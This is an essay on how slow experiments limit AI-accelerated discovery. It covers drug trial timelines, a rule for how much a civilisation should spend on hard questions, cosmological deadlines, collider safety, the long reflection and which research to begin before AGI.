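AI can suggest an explanation much faster than a laboratory can test it. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation, which they hadn't yet published. But the system had help from a paper they published in 2023, which contained an important part of the answer.

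Penadés's team had needed much of that time for experiments that showed the explanation was right. If they had started with the AI's suggestion, they could have skipped some dead ends, but they would still have had to grow the bacteria and do the decisive tests. Nobody has worked out how many years this would have saved.

A similar case caused a dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If this is right, the laboratory work took by far the longest. Claude's contribution might still have been valuable, but we can't use it to estimate how long the discovery would have taken without the group's data. An AI choosing the experiments from the start might have needed fewer of them, or it might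 have spent most of the four years waiting for results.

### A drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Its chemists made fewer than 80 molecules before they settled on one. The approximate timeline is as follows.

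| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein, designing and testing molecules | mid-2019 to February 2021 | 18 months |
| Safety studies before the first human dose | February to November 2021 | 9 months |
| Early trials in healthy volunteers and preparation for the next trial | November 2021 to mid-2023 | 19 months |
| First trial in patients, up to the announcement of results | mid-2023 to November 2024 | 17 months |

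Insilico says that drug companies usually take several years to complete the first stage, so AI may have saved a good deal of time there. But even if AI had completed that stage instantly, getting results in patients would still have taken 45 months, rather than 63. The first stage's 18 months included making the molecules and testing them on cells and animals, which a better AI could have reduced but not eliminated.

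The first trial in patients lasted 17 months, but each of the 71 participants took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks. Researchers spent the rest of the time recruiting patients, following them up and analysing the data. More hospitals could have recruited patients faster, and AI could have done the analysis in days, but neither could have shortened the 12 weeks.

On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more at the end of the trial than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the groups were small and the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

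A larger trial would take longer. Before regulators approved nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, two trials followed 1,066 patients for 52 weeks. Patients on placebo lost a little over 200 millilitres of lung capacity in that year. A much stronger drug might show its effect sooner and in fewer patients.

Some of the waiting also comes from the way people organise trials. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, drawing on years of earlier research into related viruses. The United States authorised the vaccine that December. Governments had paid for factories before the results were in, and the company had overlapped stages that usually follow one another. The final trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and its organisers had to wait until enough of them caught the virus. More volunteers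 would have shortened that wait, but they wouldn't shorten a trial of whether a lung drug still works after a year.

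## How a bottleneck would shape priorities

Some answers will stay expensive or slow to get, however good AI becomes. A civilisation then has to decide which of them to pay for, and when.

### How much an answer is worth

Suppose a civilisation spends a share s of all its resources on one question. With probability p, the answer raises the value it gets from every remaining resource by a fraction g, so a g of 1 means that the value doubles. On average, the project pays if

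(1 − s) × (1 + pg) > 1, or equivalently s < pg / (1 + pg).

The table gives the largest share worth spending.

| Gain if the answer helps (g) | Limit when p is 0.01 | Limit when p is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 | 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 100 | 50 per cent | 91 per cent |

Here p is the chance that the answer leads to a better plan, which is different from the chance that the experiment works.

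A g of 100 means that existing plans would achieve only about 1 per cent of what is possible. Sandberg gave 80,000 Hours a reason to take such an extreme figure seriously. Pleasure and pain probably existed long before any animal had a sense of justice, so there may be further kinds of value that no existing mind can recognise. If he is right, finding them could matter more than everything people care about today. However, the search would probably require philosophy and new kinds of minds, and it isn't obvious that a large instrument would help.

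The limit is always below 100 per cent, so a project that is certain to need more than everything the civilisation will ever have is not worth starting, however valuable the answer. Gooen's remark about projects that would take far more than all the available time can be right only if the civilisation is uncertain how much a project will take and is willing to give up. We can also work out when it should give up.

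Take the illustrative range used earlier, in which a question could cost anything from 10^-20 to 10^10 times the civilisation's resources. Suppose the civilisation has spent a share z without success, and that the answer, if it comes, is sure to bring the gain g. It should stop when the expected gain from spending a little more falls to the amount spent, which happens when

g × (1 − z) = z × ln(10^10 / z).

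When g is 1, that point comes at about 3.7 per cent of its resources, and the chance of having found the answer by then is 62 per cent. When g is 100, the point comes at about 81 per cent, and the chance is 66 per cent.

The rule assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much. If their value rises only with their square root, the limit for a p of 0.1 and a g of 1 increases from 9 to 17 per cent, because a rich civilisation loses less by giving some up. The rule also covers only a single decision. When several questions compete for the same budget, passing the test isn't enough, and the civilisation should start with those that offer the most for the resources they use.

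### Growing before experimenting

A growing civilisation can often use a smaller share of its resources on an experiment if it waits. If its resources double every year, an instrument that would take 10 per cent of them now will take about 0.01 per cent in ten years.

But spending 10 per cent of the economy to buy the instrument early is a smaller setback than it seems, because an economy that doubles every year grows back a lost tenth in about eight weeks. It would recover from losing 99 per cent in less than seven years, if the remaining 1 per cent could keep doubling at the same rate. People alive at the time would notice the loss. But if the number of galaxies within reach ultimately limits what the civilisation can achieve, a delay of a few years hardly changes that limit.

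Growth makes experiments cheaper, so the best time to run one depends mostly on when someone needs the answer. A survey for inhabited galaxies will be cheaper the later it starts, but it should allow enough time to build and use the telescopes before the settlement probes leave. Research into dangers that could end growth, such as engineered diseases, shouldn't wait for growth to make it cheaper.

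### The price of waiting

Waiting might also waste an enormous number of lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, his estimate rises to about 10^29 lives per second.

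Yet Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This conclusion assumes that the goal is as many good lives as possible, whenever they occur. Bostrom noted that people who care only about those who exist now, or will exist anyway, should give more weight to speed, because people alive today will die of old age unless technology prevents it. They would want medical research early, even if waiting made it cheaper.

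Delay also loses galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that we could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, and that this region shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. A million-year delay would lose 0.02 per cent of them, and a billion-year delay about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would be within reach. On these figures, a century-long experiment makes up for the delay if it improves the expected value of the future by one part in 50 million.

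Ord's work also suggests that the waste Bostrom describes may be smaller than it looks. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could use that method on a large scale, the lost starlight would matter very little, and most of the lives Bostrom counts as lost would only be delayed.

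Sandberg described such deadlines to 80,000 Hours as ticking clocks. Another of his examples is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen useful for fusion. Most of it formed in the Big Bang, and it is gradually being used up. He considers the loss of galaxies a slow clock, but thinks we should look for faster ones. That search should come early, because a civilisation needs to know its deadlines before it can decide what to postpone.

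Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, has a constant density. Data from DESI, an instrument on a four-metre telescope in Arizona, suggest that the density may be changing. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, DESI's data alone differ from constant dark energy by 2.3 standard deviations. Adding the microwave background and supernova observations raises the difference to between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which supernovae are included. Physicists usually require 5 before they claim a discovery.

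Other evidence is mixed. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. The Dark Energy Survey found that two leading models fit its measurements of the universe's expansion equally well (Live Science's *'The dream has come true'*). But Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that a major survey's final results do not quite fit the leading theory.

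A modest change in dark energy would leave Ord's conclusions roughly the same. If dark energy faded enough for the expansion to stop speeding up, galaxies would stay within reach for much longer. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, which would create a new deadline. Physicists may learn more about how long galaxies will stay within reach from the full five-year analysis by DESI, an instrument on a telescope that opened in 1973. That analysis should appear in 2027.

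Waiting would reduce the energy some research needs, even without growth. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and space is getting colder. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as much computing as it can now. He warns that nobody may be able to build hardware that works at such temperatures, and some physicists question the approach. If it works, a civilisation with a huge calculation to run should gather matter early, before the expansion of the universe carries it away, and start calculating much later.

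### Evidence that will disappear

A civilisation can also wait so long that it loses the evidence. Astronomers know about the Big Bang mainly from the way distant galaxies recede, the cosmic microwave background and the proportions of the lightest elements. In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Krauss and Scherrer (2007) worked out how all three will vanish.

In about 100 billion years, every galaxy outside the Local Group will be beyond reach, and its light will then fade until it is undetectable. By that time, the background radiation will be about a trillion times weaker. Before the universe is 50 times its present age, the radiation's wavelength will be so long that the thin gas between the stars will keep it out of the galaxy. Stars will also have made so much helium and destroyed so much deuterium that their original proportions will be very hard to work out.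 Krauss and Scherrer think astronomers then would see a single galaxy in an empty, apparently unchanging universe.

Loeb (2011), in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars*, replies that those astronomers would still have one source of evidence in the stars thrown out of our galaxy. The black hole at the galaxy's centre throws one out roughly every 100,000 years, and this should continue for a very long time. Once such a star is more than about 7.5 million light-years away, the expansion of space pushes it outward more strongly than the galaxy's gravity pulls it back. Astronomers could measure that acceleration to work out the density of dark energy. Together with the ages of the oldest stars, this would let them reconstruct much of the history of the universe.

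Loeb also points out that future astronomers may have our textbooks. A civilisation that keeps good records would not need to rely on runaway stars, but records cover only what somebody thought to measure. If a new theory in 200 billion years predicted a faint pattern in the microwave background, nobody could go back and look for it. The safest approach would be to map the whole sky in as much detail as possible and keep the raw data. There are billions of years left to do this, and the maps will take a smaller share of resources as the civilisation grows.

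### Unknowns that could change large decisions

Whether machines can be conscious may matter more than any other open question. By Bostrom's two estimates, a star could support about 10^15 times as many computer minds as biological people. If those minds would have good lives, filling the galaxies with biological people would waste almost all of the opportunity, but if they would feel nothing, a civilisation that replaced itself with them would lose everything of value. The spending rule would therefore justify using nearly any amount of resources to find the answer.

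Nobody knows which experiments to fund to find out whether an AI is conscious. In 2025 a group of laboratories published a test of two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people, and the results challenged both. Such experiments rely on people saying what they experience. An AI trained on human writing could say the same things whether or not it felt anything, so a better brain scanner wouldn't settle the question. Most of the remaining work seems to be philosophical, though experiments on brains can still rule out some theories.

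Finding other civilisations mostly requires telescopes. Ord suggests searching sky surveys for large regions where the galaxies look altered. Civilisations that spread between galaxies may be very rare, but astronomers can check billions of galaxies at once. Waiting until we see one might not be safe, though. If a civilisation expanded at half the speed of light, it would already be halfway to us when we first saw it. One that expanded at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after we noticed it.

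We could also learn about our own prospects by searching for civilisations that have spread between galaxies. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) includes an unknown, q, for the fraction of civilisations at our stage that later spread this way. If civilisations like ours are common and a thorough search finds none that have spread, q is probably small, unless those that spread travel too fast for us to see them coming.

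The stability of empty space affects how long a civilisation can plan for. Physicists think that space may not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a bubble of the lower state could form and grow at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. In 2017 Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated that such a bubble should take around 10^139 years to form if there are no unknown particles. Their estimate depends strongly on the mass of the top quark, which the first stage of the Future Circular Collider could measure more precisely.

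The physicist Don Page reached a very different answer by reasoning alone. In *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?*, he argues that if the universe lasted forever, random fluctuations would produce endless observers with jumbled experiences, who would vastly outnumber ordinary observers like us. Orderly experiences like ours would then be extremely unlikely, so Page suspects that the universe won't last that long. A companion paper, *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, considers how soon it might end. Page's argument assumes that we are random members of the set of all observers. Physicists dispute that assumption and whether such fluctuations happen at all.

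If Page were right, saving energy to compute in 500 billion years would be a mistake. Whether he is right matters less for the decision to spread out. Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem, because space expands too fast for one bubble to reach everything. Settling distant galaxies would therefore be good insurance whether the danger was 20 billion or 10^139 years away.

Limits on computing depend partly on mathematics, since a better algorithm can make an impossible calculation easy, and partly on how efficient hardware can get. At today's temperature in deep space, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. If solving chess took a million erasures for each of its 10^44 positions, the minimum energy would be about seven seconds of the Sun's output. If each erasure took a million times the minimum, solving chess would take about 80 days of the Sun's output. Engineers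 would have to build and test hardware to find out how close to the minimum they can get. Even with perfect hardware, the total amount of computation may be finite. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that conscious life made of matter can't plausibly last for ever in any universe.

The lifetime of matter would set the final deadline for such slow computing, and physicists can learn it only by observation. Measuring it probably deserves the lowest priority of the five, because the plan to wait would be the same for any lifetime still possible. Space should stop getting colder after about 1.4 trillion years, while protons appear to last at least 10^34 years.

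### Who would pay for one enormous project

The reasoning so far assumes a single decision-maker, but the civilisation may consist of rivals. Suppose three rivals each control a third of all resources and would benefit equally from an answer. With a p of 0.1 and a g of 1, the project is worth up to 9 per cent of the total. Each rival would spend up to 9 per cent of its own third, which is 3 per cent of the total. If the project required 5 per cent of the total, it would benefit everyone, but no rival would fund it alone. CERN deals with this problem by charging its member states roughly in proportion to their national income.

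If the answer gave its owner power over the others, they might spend too much instead. Three secret projects at 5 per cent each would use 15 per cent to get one answer, and the winner might not share it. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main method of public-key encryption. American researchers published the same method in 1977, but GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997. Duplicating this mathematics wasted very little compared with duplicating an instrument that used a star's whole output.

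Such an instrument would be hard to hide. It would give off as much heat as the star gave off light, and its owners' rivals would see that heat with infrared telescopes. The rivals could therefore check from a distance whether others were keeping an agreement to build no such instrument, or only one, but not whether the owners were reporting the results honestly.

Agreements would get harder to reach as the civilisation spread. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that news of a discovery on one side of an intergalactic civilisation might take a billion years to reach the other. He thinks people should settle some common standards before they expand. Rules on sharing results and on dangerous experiments would be sensible to include.

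### Experiments that might be dangerous

The best-developed arguments about whether an experiment could destroy the world concern colliders. Before the LHC started, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a bubble of vacuum decay. In a 2008 safety review for CERN, John Ellis and four other physicists calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would.

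A possible flaw was that anything a cosmic ray creates moves very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while something made in a collider might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this the same year by showing that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop any black hole a cosmic ray creates, yet many of these stars have survived for a very long time.

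Another problem with arguments from survival is that nobody would be here to make them if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way around this in 2005. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster was likely. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters happen to a planet less than once in a billion years.

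The safety argument may also be wrong. In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that this possibility can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given such a mistake is one in 1,000, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times their estimate. AGI could find many mistakes, but it might miss those that rest on an assumption it shares with the physicists.

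The spending rule can include such risks. If an experiment has a probability d of destroying everything, it pays when

(1 − s) × (1 − d) × (1 + pg) > 1.

A risk of one in 1,000 therefore counts the same as spending 0.1 per cent of all resources. The LHC's risk appears to be vastly smaller, but its results may not change any large decision, so even a very small risk needs some justification.

A collider at the Planck energy would be much harder to defend as safe. Cosmic rays must sometimes collide head-on in space, as Piet Hut and Martin Rees noted in 1983, but the combined energy of two of the most energetic on record would be less than a ten-millionth of the Planck energy. We therefore know of no natural collisions energetic enough to be evidence that such a machine would be safe.

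Moving a dangerous experiment far away would help with many risks, but not with vacuum decay. The bubble of decayed vacuum would grow at nearly the speed of light, so it would destroy almost anyone close enough to receive the experiment's result, shortly after the result reached them.

### Reflecting before expanding

One of the best arguments for a long reflection is that delay would lose very little. On Ord's figures, reflecting for ten thousand years would lose about two millionths of the reachable galaxies. The delay would be worth it if people learned anything important about what to do with the rest.

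The economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody could safely stop the world from changing for that long. Many small choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing them all would take something like a world government, with far more control over people's lives than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic requires. People would also get used to an unchanging world and come to prefer it. If ending the reflection took a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

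Some defenders reply that most of human history was fairly static by modern standards, and that uncontrolled change could be worse. The comparison with history isn't very reassuring, because early societies changed little mostly for lack of technology, and nobody had to stop them from using it. The permanent stagnation Hanson worries about would also matter more than the galaxies lost to delay, even if it were unlikely. On Ord's figures, a 1 per cent chance of it is as bad as a delay of about 50 million years. So the main dispute is whether people could design institutions that slow down irreversible steps without becoming permanent themselves.

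Experiments that need vast amounts of energy and material make a long reflection harder to organise. If answering some of the questions requires instruments powered by a large part of the Sun's output, people would have to build a huge industry in space before they could finish reflecting. They might have to take apart a planet for materials, which is hard to reverse. This work would change society a great deal, and whoever controlled the industry could end the reflection whenever they liked.

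A compromise would be to use the Solar System as a laboratory and leave everything else alone. Ord estimates that at least 10^21 stars are within reach, so using up the Sun would consume a negligible share of them. The civilisation could build enormous telescopes and computers, then wait for their results before sending probes to settle other stars. Enforcing this would still require a powerful authority, because a group with that much energy could launch its own probes. But the authority would need to control only launches out of the Solar System, rather than all irreversible change.

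This might not be enough for every question. For example, a proton collider at the Planck energy would need the output of many stars, so the civilisation would have to expand before it could run one. But no known decision depends on the results, so the collider could wait until after the reflection.

### What to start before AGI

People today face a smaller version of the same choice. If AGI arrives within a few decades, it could do much of the research people do now, so some of that work can wait. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that later AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. Work on that question today is then worth only about a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

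Pure mathematics, fundamental theory and the design of very large instruments could reasonably wait for AGI if the only aim is to get the answers, because they need mostly thought and no urgent decision depends on them. The second stage of the Future Circular Collider wouldn't start until after 2070, and by then AGI might have designed something much better. The argument for waiting is weaker for the first stage, because physicists could begin it soon and cancelling it might break up teams whose skills would be hard to replace if AGI came late.

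Other work can't wait for better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some problems will arrive before there is AI that people can trust to solve them. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only while nobody has a decisive advantage.

Studies that take years to collect data also need to start early. An AGI built in 2040 could analyse a blood sample from 2027 in ways nobody has thought of yet, but only if someone had collected the sample at the time. If technology then advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a ten-year study begun after AGI would finish only after a century's worth of progress at today's rate.

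Old samples can spare researchers years of data collection, as a study of multiple sclerosis shows. The US military had kept blood from millions of its personnel, mostly left over from HIV tests. In 2022 researchers used these samples to compare people's blood before and after they developed the disease, and found that infection with the Epstein–Barr virus raised the risk about 32-fold. Without the stored blood, the researchers would have needed to follow a huge number of healthy young people for many years.

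The most useful collections would probably come from following many people from middle age or earlier, taking regular samples of blood and other tissue, and keeping good records of their health. Researchers should store more than they can currently afford to analyse, because AGI should make the analysis cheaper. Long records of ecosystems and the climate are worth continuing for the same reason.

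Some evidence is disappearing much faster than the microwave background. Scientists in the Ice Memory project are drilling cores from glaciers that may soon melt and storing them in Antarctica, so that later researchers can study the air and dust trapped inside. Species and languages are also dying out before anyone has properly recorded them. Collecting DNA and recordings now would take a tiny share of the world's resources, and no later spending could recover what is lost.
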